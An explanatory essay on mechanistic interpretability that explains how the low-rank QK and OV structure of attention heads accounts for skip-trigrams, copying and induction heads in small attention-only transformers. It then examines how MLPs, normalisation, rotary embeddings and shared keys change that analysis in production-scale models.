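# Low-rank structure in attention heads as a way to interpret larger language models

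## Attention heads, low rank and the question of scale

An attention head is the part of a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, that moves information from one position in a text to another. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, took an early interest in heads because their mathematics is unusually simple. Apart from one nonlinear step, two matrices describe everything a head does. Both have low rank, which means roughly that they respond to only a few of the possible directions in their input.

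In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this structure to explain a good deal of what very small transformers do. Their models had at most two layers, typically with 12 heads in each, and no MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons that follow attention in a normal transformer). GPT-3, which they compared them with, has 96 layers and MLPs throughout. Elhage and colleagues described their result as a foothold. We don't yet know whether the same approach still helps in a model of GPT-3's size or larger, and the answer depends considerably on what one means by "low rank".

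### How a head works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the result back in. The stream's length, d_model, is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

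We write x_i for the residual stream at position i. An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Its queries, keys and values are vectors of length d_head, the head dimension, which is often 64 or 128.

1. At every position the head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i, each of length d_head.
2. The score for position i attending to position j is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by √d_head. In a model that generates text from left to right, j can't come after i.
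3. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. The head sums the values with those weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, multiplies the sum by W_O, and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream at position i.

All the heads in a layer do this in parallel. Textbooks usually describe stacking their results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, so heads can validly be studied one at a time.

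Substituting step 1 into step 2, and leaving aside the division by √d_head, gives the score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. The score therefore depends only on the two residual stream vectors and a single d_model by d_model matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The output simplifies in a similar way. The attention weights are numbers that mix positions, while W_V and W_O act on the vector within a position, so the mixing can happen before or after W_V and W_O are applied, and the head's output is Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j. W_QK sets the score for how much one position attends to another, and the product W_OV = W_O W_V determines what the head writes when it does.

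There is a good reason to prefer these products to the four original matrices. Rotate every query and every key by the same rotation and, in the plain form of attention above, all the scores stay exactly as they were. The 17th coordinate of a query therefore has no fixed meaning, and anyone who tries to interpret it is interpreting an accident of training. W_QK doesn't change under the rotation. (Nobody runs a model in the folded form, which would waste an enormous amount of computation. It is a way of looking at a head.)

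### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can have rank 1, if every output is a multiple of the same vector.

In a toy residual stream of length 3, a head might have an OV matrix with two rows of zeros and a third row of (3, 4, 0). This matrix maps the vector (2, 1, 7) to (0, 0, 10), and maps (4, −3, 7) to (0, 0, 0) because 3 × 4 and 4 × (−3) cancel. The head responds to only one input direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and writes along only one output direction, (0, 0, 1), with a strength of 5. The first vector extends 2 units along the input direction, so its output has length 2 × 5 = 10. The second is perpendicular to the input direction, so it contributes nothing. If the two vectors are at different positions and the head attends equally to both, it adds (0, 0, 5) to the stream.

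Singular value decomposition (SVD) expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices. Each of these, called a singular component, has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, describes each component of an OV matrix as one direction that the head reads from the residual stream, one that it writes, and a number for how strongly the first maps to the second. In a QK matrix, each component has a query-side direction for the attending position and a key-side direction for the attended position, and it raises the attention score when each position has a lot of its corresponding direction.

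Rank counts every nonzero component, however small. If the toy head had a second component of strength 1, reading the third coordinate and writing the first, its rank would be 2. But each component's share of a matrix's variance is proportional to the square of its singular value. The squares here are 25 and 1, so the first component would still hold 96% of the variance. Effective rank is a less strict measure that counts the components needed to reach a stated share of the variance. At a threshold of 90%, the two-component head has effective rank 1. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the strongest components and dropping the others also gives the closest possible approximation to the original matrix at that rank.

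Models of around seven billion parameters commonly have d_model = 4096 and d_head = 128. A head's QK matrix then has 4096 × 4096 entries, about 16.8 million, but at most 128 nonzero singular values, because the head projects its inputs to vectors of length 128. That is about 3% of the 4096 dimensions, and the other 3,968 have no effect on the head's queries. Specifying those 128 components still takes about a million learned numbers (two 128 × 4096 matrices). A layer with 32 such heads also has 32 × 128 = 4096 dimensions in total, enough to cover the whole residual stream, so a layer made of low-rank heads need not be low-rank itself.

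### Four claims that go by one name

People who write that attention heads are low-rank may have any of four claims in mind.

- *The built-in bound*: the rank of a QK or OV matrix is at most d_head. This is a fact about the shapes of the matrices.
- *Concentrated weights*: training has put most of a head's strength into far fewer than d_head components. This is a claim about the trained weights, and one can check it without running the model.
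- *Narrow use*: on a given prompt or task, what the head does varies along only a few directions. This is a claim about the weights and the text together.
- *Small behaviours*: each separate thing the head does needs only a few dimensions, even if all of them together fill the head.

Only the built-in bound on a head's rank is certain. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) derives it in one line from how the QK matrix is constructed. The bound also holds with the rotary position encodings that many newer models use, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *SVD-Attention* that the rotation happens inside the space of d_head dimensions, so it can reweight the directions a head already reads but can't add a new one.

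The bound alone, though, isn't enough to work out what a head does. It holds for every head of the same size, whether trained or random, so it can't be used to distinguish a head that copies names from one that tracks closing brackets. It does narrow the search, but 128 dimensions is still a lot of room, and somebody has to find something in it. The search also takes less computation if the matrices are kept in factored form, as Elhage and colleagues recommend, because eigenvalues can then be found from a 64 by 64 matrix instead of a 50,000 by 50,000 one.

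Concentrated weights would be the most convenient finding for an interpreter, who could then take a few components from each head once and for all. It would not be enough, because a strong component can be idle. Suppose all the tokens in a text have the same amount of some key-side direction. That component adds the same number to every score in a row, and softmax ignores such a shift: scores of 2 and 1 give weights of about 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Sanyal and colleagues therefore rank components by singular value multiplied by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the two directions. (With rotary encodings the cancellation isn't exact, and an idle component can leave behind a preference for certain distances.)

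A head may also spread its strength evenly over all 128 components yet use only a few of them on any one page of text, because the residual stream on that page varies in only a few of the ways the head can respond to. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, reports this pattern in models of up to seven billion parameters and distinguishes what a head's weights allow from what the head does on a particular input. If that is right, a fixed set of directions per head is not enough, since the few that matter change with the text.

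A claim that a head uses only a narrow part of the residual stream depends on what its rank is compared with. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls the table of query-key scores in Llama 3.2 low-rank by definition, since d_head is far below the number of tokens in the text. That compares the rank with the length of the text, not the width of the residual stream, and the d_head singular values decayed only moderately. Short prompts limit the rank regardless of the head, since a prompt of 20 tokens gives a 20 by 20 table of scores, whose rank can't exceed 20.

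That leaves small behaviours, which interpretability work arguably needs most. Elhage and colleagues remark that heads are in a sense "large", because a head can carry information in up to d_head dimensions, far more than it needs to indicate whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. A model can use the spare dimensions to fit several unrelated behaviours into one head, which is then called polysemantic. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) mentions work that identifies several functions of the same weights from separate singular directions. Forty behaviours of three dimensions each would take up 120 of a head's 128 dimensions. The head's weights would look far from concentrated, yet every behaviour would be small enough to study. But some behaviours are not small. A head that copies whichever token it attends to, out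 of a vocabulary of 50,000, plausibly needs most of its dimensions.

### Features and interventions

A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, of a model's activations (the vectors it computes as it runs) that stands for something the model uses, such as a word being plural. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature.

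In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions. This can work because only a few features are active at any moment, so they seldom interfere with each other. SVD can't fully separate such features, because it returns no more directions than there are dimensions and those directions must be orthogonal. If a 128-dimensional head uses 500 overlapping features, its singular components will at best be mixtures of them. The usual response is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, which can have many more entries than the activation has dimensions.

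Two kinds of experiment test whether a component matters. Ablation removes the component by overwriting its activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces the activation with the one from another prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Patching is more precise than ablation because it keeps constant everything the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a location.

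### What would make this a practical path

It is easy to find a direction in an attention head and invent a plausible interpretation of it. A method based on low-rank structure should therefore pass four tests before we consider it a practical way to understand larger models.

First, it has to identify the real mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues warn that looking at the texts that most strongly activate a direction often yields a plausible explanation even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily, so a readable list of top tokens for a singular vector is weak evidence of a real mechanism. Interventions are better evidence, but they can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when an experimenter ablates the head that normally does a job. In one measurement the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which makes the ablated head look much less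 important than it is.

Second, the account should hold over ordinary text. A patching result applies only to the prompts used to produce it. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and one of the best-known completes sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the right next word is "Mary". In a later note on the 2021 paper, Chris Olah, one of its authors, says that researchers had analysed this circuit only on a narrow slice of text, which leaves open what its heads do elsewhere.

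The third issue is how much computation and human time the work requires. Mistral-7B, one of the models Lee measured, has 1,024 heads of dimension 128. That makes 131,072 singular components in each of the two kinds of matrix, and about half a million pairs of heads that might interact. Researchers need to decompose the weights only once, but each intervention generally requires a run of the whole model. *PatchLens* (2026) counts three runs for a single patching experiment, and serious studies repeat the experiment across layers, positions and prompts. Gradient-based approximations reduce the computation, at some risk of error. The time people need to interpret the results may be a harder limit than computation.

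Finally, the explanation should predict or change what the model does. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in much the same way, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Their highest standard is to achieve such goals competitively, against the best alternative methods and on tasks that weren't chosen to favour the method. Compressing a head to a third of its components without hurting the model's performance meets a kind of engineering goal, but it may not help us understand what the remaining third does.

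## What low rank explained in small attention-only models

Elhage and colleagues started from a transformer with no layers and added attention layers one at a time. Their models usually had 12 heads of dimension 64 per layer, which gives a residual stream of length 768. The widest had 32 heads of dimension 128. To keep the equations short, they left out biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. Of the four senses of "low rank", their analysis relies only on the built-in bound, and much of what they found doesn't depend on that either.

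### One layer as a sum of paths

A transformer with no layers uses an embedding matrix, W_E, to turn each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix, W_U, to turn that vector into logits. There is one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. If the token at position i is written as t_i, a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the logits are W_U W_E t_i. Since this prediction depends only on the current token, the model can at best learn bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

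An attention layer adds each head's output to the residual stream before W_U acts on it. Because W_U is linear, we can multiply everything out:

logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j Aʰ_ij W_U Wʰ_OV W_E t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. It rewrites a product of layers as a sum of terms, each a complete path from input tokens to output logits. The term W_U W_E t_i is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and still carries bigram statistics. Every other term passes through exactly one head, h.

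The attention weights Aʰ_ij are the only part of this expression that isn't linear in the tokens. To separate them, the researchers imagine running the model twice, once to record every attention pattern and again with those patterns frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens. That leaves two things to explain about each head, each described by a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary.

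- The QK table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the score for any current token attending to any earlier token (position also affects the score, and a few heads in these models depend mostly on position).
- The OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the amount by which attending fully to a token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token.

Combining the tables gives what the paper calls skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … current → next". One head has a large QK entry for "K" attending back to "Israel" and a large OV entry from "Israel" to "nes", so it helps to complete "Knesset". Other skip-trigrams result from how the text is split into tokens. The name "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" followed by "alph". Some heads partly specialise in this case. From "R", they attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of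 "alph".

The tables also explain some mistakes that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table makes "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". But once the head attends to "keep", what it writes depends on "keep" alone. If the OV entries for "mind" and "bay" are both 4, and the attention weight is 0.5, then each word's logit rises by 2 after either "in" or "at". So the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head must approximate a function of three tokens, f(a, b, c), by a product of two functions of two tokens, f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c). The direct path or another head may cancel part of the error, since "bay" is rare after "in". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors like this in the weights, but didn't measure how much they hurt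 the model's predictions.

Softmax makes source tokens compete for attention, so a list of skip-trigrams doesn't fully describe a one-layer model. If an earlier token has a score of 5 and ten others have scores of 0, the first token gets about 94% of the attention. Adding one more token with a score of 8 reduces the first token's share to about 5%, although its QK and OV entries haven't changed. The paper acknowledges this dependence in a footnote, but it matters for anyone who wants to predict behaviour directly from the tables. An entry describes what a head would do if nothing else in the text drew its attention, and how often that holds depends on the text.

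### Testing whether a head copies

The largest entries in the tables are interesting but not necessarily typical. Among them, the researchers most often found copying, where attending to a token raised the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. They wanted a way to detect copying automatically.

Their test for copying uses eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When M is a head's OV table, v is a weighted set of tokens, perhaps all the plural nouns, and a positive λ means that attending to this set raises the logits of the same set. We would expect a head with random weights to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In the trained one-layer model, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. This matched what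 the researchers saw when they read the tables.

The test takes little compute because reversing the order of a matrix product leaves its nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so the small matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O can replace the full table.

Elhage and colleagues nonetheless call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying rather than proof. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, suppose that attending to a changes the logits of a and b by −1 and +3, while attending to b changes them by −2 and +4. The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to a makes a less likely. This can happen because eigenvectors, unlike the directions in an SVD, needn't be at right angles to one another. Positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average, because their sum equals the sum of the table's diagonal entries (here −1 + 4 = 3), which are the effects of each token on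 its own logit.

Copying is also hard to define. In slightly larger models, the researchers saw heads that carry over some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads don't copy any individual token, but it would be odd to say they aren't copying anything. The researchers tried other definitions, such as how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. These gave broadly similar results, but none seemed fully robust.

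### Two layers and three kinds of composition

Second-layer heads read a residual stream that already includes the output of first-layer heads. Without this interaction, a second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. First-layer output can enter a second-layer head in three ways.

- In *Q-composition* it feeds into the later head's query, so it changes where the head attends by altering the vector at the attending position.
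- In *K-composition* it feeds into the later head's keys, so it changes where the head attends by altering the vectors at the positions that might receive attention.
- In *V-composition* it feeds into the later head's values, so it changes what the head moves and leaves the attention pattern alone.

V-composition of two heads behaves like an extra head, with attention pattern A²A¹ and OV matrix W²_OV W¹_OV, where the superscripts number the layers. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, one head that attends to the previous clause and another that attends to the subject of a clause could together copy information from the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition don't produce a new head in this way, because they act inside the softmax.

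*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) derives Q- and K-composition by writing the residual stream at each position as an earlier head's contribution plus everything else. This splits a later head's attention score, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, into four terms. The first doesn't involve the earlier head. In the second, the earlier head contributes only on the key side, through W_QK W_OV (K-composition), and in the third only on the query side, through W_QKᵀ W_OV (Q-composition). In the fourth, it contributes on both sides. Across all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2, a standard model with MLPs, the normalised size of the fourth term was never more than 0.35 times that of the smaller one-sided term. This gives some justification for concentrating on Q- and K-composition separately.

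To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use the ratio

‖W₁W₂‖_F / (‖W₁‖_F ‖W₂‖_F)

Here W₂ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and W₁ is the later head's W_QKᵀ for Q-composition, W_QK for K-composition or W_OV for V-composition. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* calls this ratio the composition score and uses the same form for other relationships between heads.

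For rank-1 matrices, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier head writes and the direction the later head reads. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0.5 when they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 when they are at right angles. For larger ranks, the score combines all the pairs of directions, weighted by their strengths. Because the score uses only the weights, it also includes components that ordinary text doesn't activate.

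The researchers first reported that the only significant composition in the two-layer model they studied most closely was K-composition, between a single first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token and a few second-layer heads. Olah later published a correction, because the researchers' library for fast calculations on low-rank matrices had swapped the order of a matrix product. Swapping the order preserves the eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. For some matrices A and B, both AB and BA have only zero eigenvalues, yet AB has norm 1 and BA has norm 0. The corrected diagram kept the K-composition with the previous-token head, but also showed that two of the second-layer heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

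Virtual heads mattered little in this model. The researchers checked this with a series of runs, all using attention patterns recorded from a normal run.

1. In one run they saved each head's output but added nothing to the residual stream, which left only the direct path.
2. In the next they added the outputs saved from that run, which allowed paths through a single head.
3. Adding the outputs saved from the second run then allowed paths through two heads.

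Comparing the model's loss (its average prediction error) between runs shows how much each extra step helps. Paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly, and most of the benefit came from single heads in the second layer. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, the result does not measure Q- or K-composition.

### How an induction head works

These second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Suppose the text so far is "Dursley and D", with the name split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has to predict the next token.

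| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | D | start marker |
| 2 | urs | D |
| 3 | ley | urs |
| 4 | and | ley |
| 5 | D | and |

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies a representation of that token into the residual stream. Position 2 now holds both "urs", from its own embedding, and "D", from its neighbour.
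2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the current token, "D".
3. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, in effect the right-hand column of the table. This is the K-composition. The key at position 2 represents "D", so it matches the query. If the match scores 6 and every other position scores 0, position 2 receives about 99% of the attention.
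4. The head's value comes from the token at position 2 itself. The OV matrix is a copying matrix, so the head raises the logit of "urs".

The score in step 3 is t_5ᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E t_1, where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. The product W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E is another table with a row and a column for every token. For an induction head, its diagonal should be large, since the head has to match each token with itself. If the current token hasn't occurred earlier, the induction head attends to the start marker and adds almost nothing.

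A single ordinary attention layer can't do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which studies the mechanism in a model with two attention layers of one head each, explains that the token to be copied and the second occurrence of its predecessor initially share no information. The model has to carry "D" to the position of "urs" before any head at position 5 can find it there. A one-layer model can only attend to tokens that are generally plausible continuations, regardless of which word came before them in this text.

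Elhage and colleagues had two further reasons to believe this account. When they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of which words usually go together is useless, the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also found that the eigenvalues of both the OV tables and the K-composition table above were strongly positive for all the induction heads. This second result isn't circular, even though the researchers had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, because a composition score doesn't measure the signs of the eigenvalues. A table that matched each token with unrelated ones could score just as highly.

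*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks K-composition scores during the training of another two-layer attention-only model, with d_model = 256. The scores between the heads that become previous-token heads and those that become induction heads rise during the stages in which the induction mechanism forms. The induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads later fall. Training therefore seems to build up this connection selectively.

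Induction heads can also be built with Q-composition instead of K-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes an example in which the token "D" appears at positions 1 and 5. At position 5, a first-layer head attends to the earlier "D" and copies its position. A second-layer head uses that position in its query, shifts it by one, and attends to position 2. This works only if the residual stream contains positions that heads can copy. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues report evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, but note that their own models couldn't use it because they supply position only to queries and keys. Identical behaviour on repeated text can therefore come from different circuits. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, partly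 because analysing weights is much harder in large models with MLPs.

### Where low rank matters and where linearity is enough

Path expansion would work equally well if every head had full rank. It only requires heads to read from and write to the residual stream linearly once the attention pattern is fixed. The QK and OV tables, skip-trigrams and virtual heads follow from the same linearity. The "keep … in bay" error occurs because where a head attends is computed separately from what it writes, and it would remain in a head with 768 dimensions. Copying eigenvalues are also well defined at any rank.

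Low rank limits how much the tables can contain. The OV table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, but each is the dot product of two 64-dimensional vectors, one for the attended token and one for the predicted token, so about 6.4 million numbers determine the whole table. The entries can't all vary independently, which is presumably part of why a copying head also raises the logits of similar tokens.

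Low rank is most useful for explaining composition. At position 2, the residual stream has to hold both "urs" and "D" and keep them distinct. The induction head's keys must depend on the previous token and not the current one. Otherwise, the head would attend to the earlier "D" itself and predict "D" again. This is easy if the previous-token head writes to a small subspace that the token embeddings barely use, and the induction head's keys read from that subspace. Elhage and colleagues note that d_head is usually between a tenth and a hundredth of d_model, so heads can easily avoid interfering with each other. They also found that in models with a large d_model, the embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves room for heads to pass information through other subspaces.

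For two random matrices, the expected composition score is about 1/√d_model, whatever their ranks, which is 0.036 when d_model is 768. Two heads that each spread their strength evenly over 64 directions score 1/√64 = 0.125 if the space one writes to coincides with the space the other reads from, and 0 if those spaces are at right angles. If both heads instead had full rank, with their strength spread evenly over all 768 directions, every pair would score 0.036, because the later head would read everything the earlier one writes. The score then couldn't distinguish pairs of heads that compose from pairs that don't.

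The built-in bound makes selective communication possible, but whether any two heads communicate depends on training. The bound also doesn't guarantee that channels stay separate, since one layer's heads can together fill the residual stream and later layers have to share the same space. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) checks whether two heads communicate by comparing their subspaces directly, in a two-layer model with one head per layer. It takes the subspace spanned by the main directions that the first head writes and the subspace spanned by those that the second head's QK matrix reads, then finds the closest match between a vector in one and a vector in the other. This measure is lenient because one shared direction is enough for a perfect score, but a simple signal may need only one.

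### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

Elhage and colleagues claim only a qualified understanding of even one-layer models. They compare it to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no mystery but there are far too many numbers for anyone to hold in mind. Each head has an OV table and a QK table, each with 2.5 billion entries. They hoped some matrix decomposition would summarise these tables well, but said they didn't yet have a clear right answer.

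Individual entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for a useful skip-trigram because another head already handles it. There is also no obvious way to compare QK entries across different current tokens, because softmax depends only on differences between scores for the same current token.

The absence of MLPs is a more serious gap, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a major weakness. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and because they are nonlinear, one can't multiply through them as one can through attention layers with a frozen attention pattern. Less than the remaining third can be studied while ignoring MLPs, because many heads use the output of MLPs or produce input for them. Elhage and colleagues claimed only that their framework and the idea of induction heads would remain "at least partially relevant" for larger models.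 A few months later Olsson and colleagues, many of them the same people, wrote that they still couldn't reverse engineer an induction head in a model with MLP layers.

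## What changes in a production-scale transformer

Heads in a large model still have QK and OV matrices of rank at most d_head. Elhage and colleagues derived much more than this bound because their models contained little besides attention heads. Production models add MLP layers and normalisation, encode position differently, and often share keys between heads or compress them. Some of these changes invalidate much more of the algebra than others.

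### MLP layers

An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W_I to get the inputs to its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to produce its output. Elhage and colleagues show that path expansion still works as far as the neurons' inputs. For a first-layer head, the table W_I W_OV W_E shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers each neuron's input.

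The expansion stops at the nonlinear function. Suppose a neuron outputs its input minus 1.5, or zero if that would be negative. If two heads each contribute 1 to the input, the output is 0.5, but either head alone would produce 0. There is no correct way to divide the 0.5 between them. From the second layer on, heads also read such outputs, so their token-to-token tables leave out much of what they respond to.

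An attention score can still be decomposed exactly for one text at a time. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of components that wrote to the two positions. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the input to a last-layer head is a sum of 144 vectors: the embedding, 132 outputs of earlier heads and 11 MLP outputs. Its score therefore has 144 × 144 = 20,736 terms, leaving aside biases and normalisation. But the experimenter has to record the MLP outputs for each new text, because they can't be calculated from the attention weights alone.

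MLPs also make the residual stream more crowded. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read. Two heads may therefore have perfectly matched weights while a component between them erases the first head's output, and a composition score can't detect this.

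### Normalisation

Before each layer reads from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the average is a fixed linear map, so one can multiply it into W_Q, W_K and W_V along with the learned weights. This changes the singular vectors, so it has to come before the SVD. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to the vector lets the matrices include the bias too. They can't include the division, because the standard deviation differs from one vector to the next.

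If s_i and s_j are the standard deviations at the two positions, the score becomes x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (s_i s_j), where W_QK now includes the fixed parts. The factor s_i is the same for every score in a row, so it makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter without changing the order of the scores. The factor s_j can change the order, since dividing scores of 6 and 4 by standard deviations of 3 and 1 gives 2 and 4.

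The small-model algebra therefore still holds, except for scale factors that vary with the input. On a given text we can record these factors and treat them as constants, which makes everything linear again. In the first layer we can normalise every token embedding in advance. The scaling changes how strongly a head reads and writes along its directions but leaves the directions the same. Elhage and colleagues warn that these changes in strength make it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers.

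### Rotary position embeddings

The 2021 models added position vectors to the residual stream's contents just before computing queries and keys. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) explains, RoPE groups the d_head coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair f rotates by θ_f = b^(−2f/d_head) radians per token, where f starts at 0 and b is typically 10,000.

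Let R_i be the rotation for position i. The score, again without the division by √d_head, is

(R_i W_Q x_i)ᵀ (R_j W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_iᵀ R_j W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K x_j, with Δ = j − i.

The last step holds because rotating back by i positions and forward by j positions is the same as rotating by j − i positions. A head therefore has a separate QK matrix, W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K, for every offset Δ = j − i. The usual W_Qᵀ W_K is the matrix for Δ = 0, so its SVD is exact only for a token attending to itself, whereas we usually want to know how a token attends to other tokens.

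How much this matters depends on which pairs a head uses. If a query and a key both have length 1 and point the same way within the fastest pair, they contribute 1 to the score at offset 0, about 0.54 at a distance of one token and −0.99 at three. In the slowest pair of a 128-dimensional head, the same match still contributes 0.99 at 1,000 tokens. A head that matches the same content at any distance presumably relies on slow pairs, so the SVD at offset 0 would be a good approximation for it. In partial RoPE, some pairs are left unrotated, and the fixed matrix is exact for those.

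Some evidence suggests that the approximation works. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes an experiment with features that depend on position and features that don't. The singular vectors of the offset-0 matrix aligned strongly with the position-independent features, about as well as they did without RoPE, and also aligned with the positional pair. Sanyal and colleagues use the offset-0 matrix of Llama-2-7B to choose which components to keep, and they bound the resulting error at every offset.

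*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* keeps a single matrix by moving the rotation into the token vectors. It replaces x_i with W_Q⁺ R_i W_Q x_i, where W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, and does the same on the key side. Multiplying the new vector by W_Q gives the rotated query, so the original W_QK produces the correct score and each head needs only one SVD. The method requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank and be numerically well behaved, which the researchers checked in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The method is exact, but it turns the same residual stream vector into a different input at each position.

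RoPE also gives the coordinates of a query some meaning, which they lacked in the earlier analysis of small models. An arbitrary rotation of all queries and keys would now mix pairs of coordinates that turn at different speeds, and so change the scores. RoPE doesn't add positions to the residual stream, and neither did the 2021 models, so GPT-2's alternative induction mechanism isn't available in its direct form. The OV side is unaffected, and *RoVE* (2026) notes that W_OV remains one fixed matrix under RoPE. It proposes a new kind of attention that rotates the values too, which would make W_OV depend on the offset as well.

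### Shared, compressed and normalised keys

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of memory. *QSVD* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes several designs that reduce this memory use. In one of them, grouped-query attention, several heads share one W_K and one W_V, while each keeps its own W_Q and W_O. Every head still has a QK matrix and an OV matrix of rank at most d_head, so the algebra is still exact, but the heads in a group are no longer independent. Their QK matrices have different query-side directions, but the key-side directions all lie in the same d_head-dimensional space, set by W_K. The directions their OV matrices read also lie in a shared d_head-dimensional space, set by W_V.

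Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, has 64 heads per layer, in groups of eight that share a key matrix, with d_head = 128 and d_model = 8192. A layer's keys can therefore depend on at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 of the 8,192 dimensions, whereas 64 separate key matrices could cover all of them. If an earlier head writes into one group's key space, all eight heads can use what it writes, and their queries determine which ones do. Treating their K-composition scores as eight independent findings would overstate the evidence. Patching a key also affects all eight heads.

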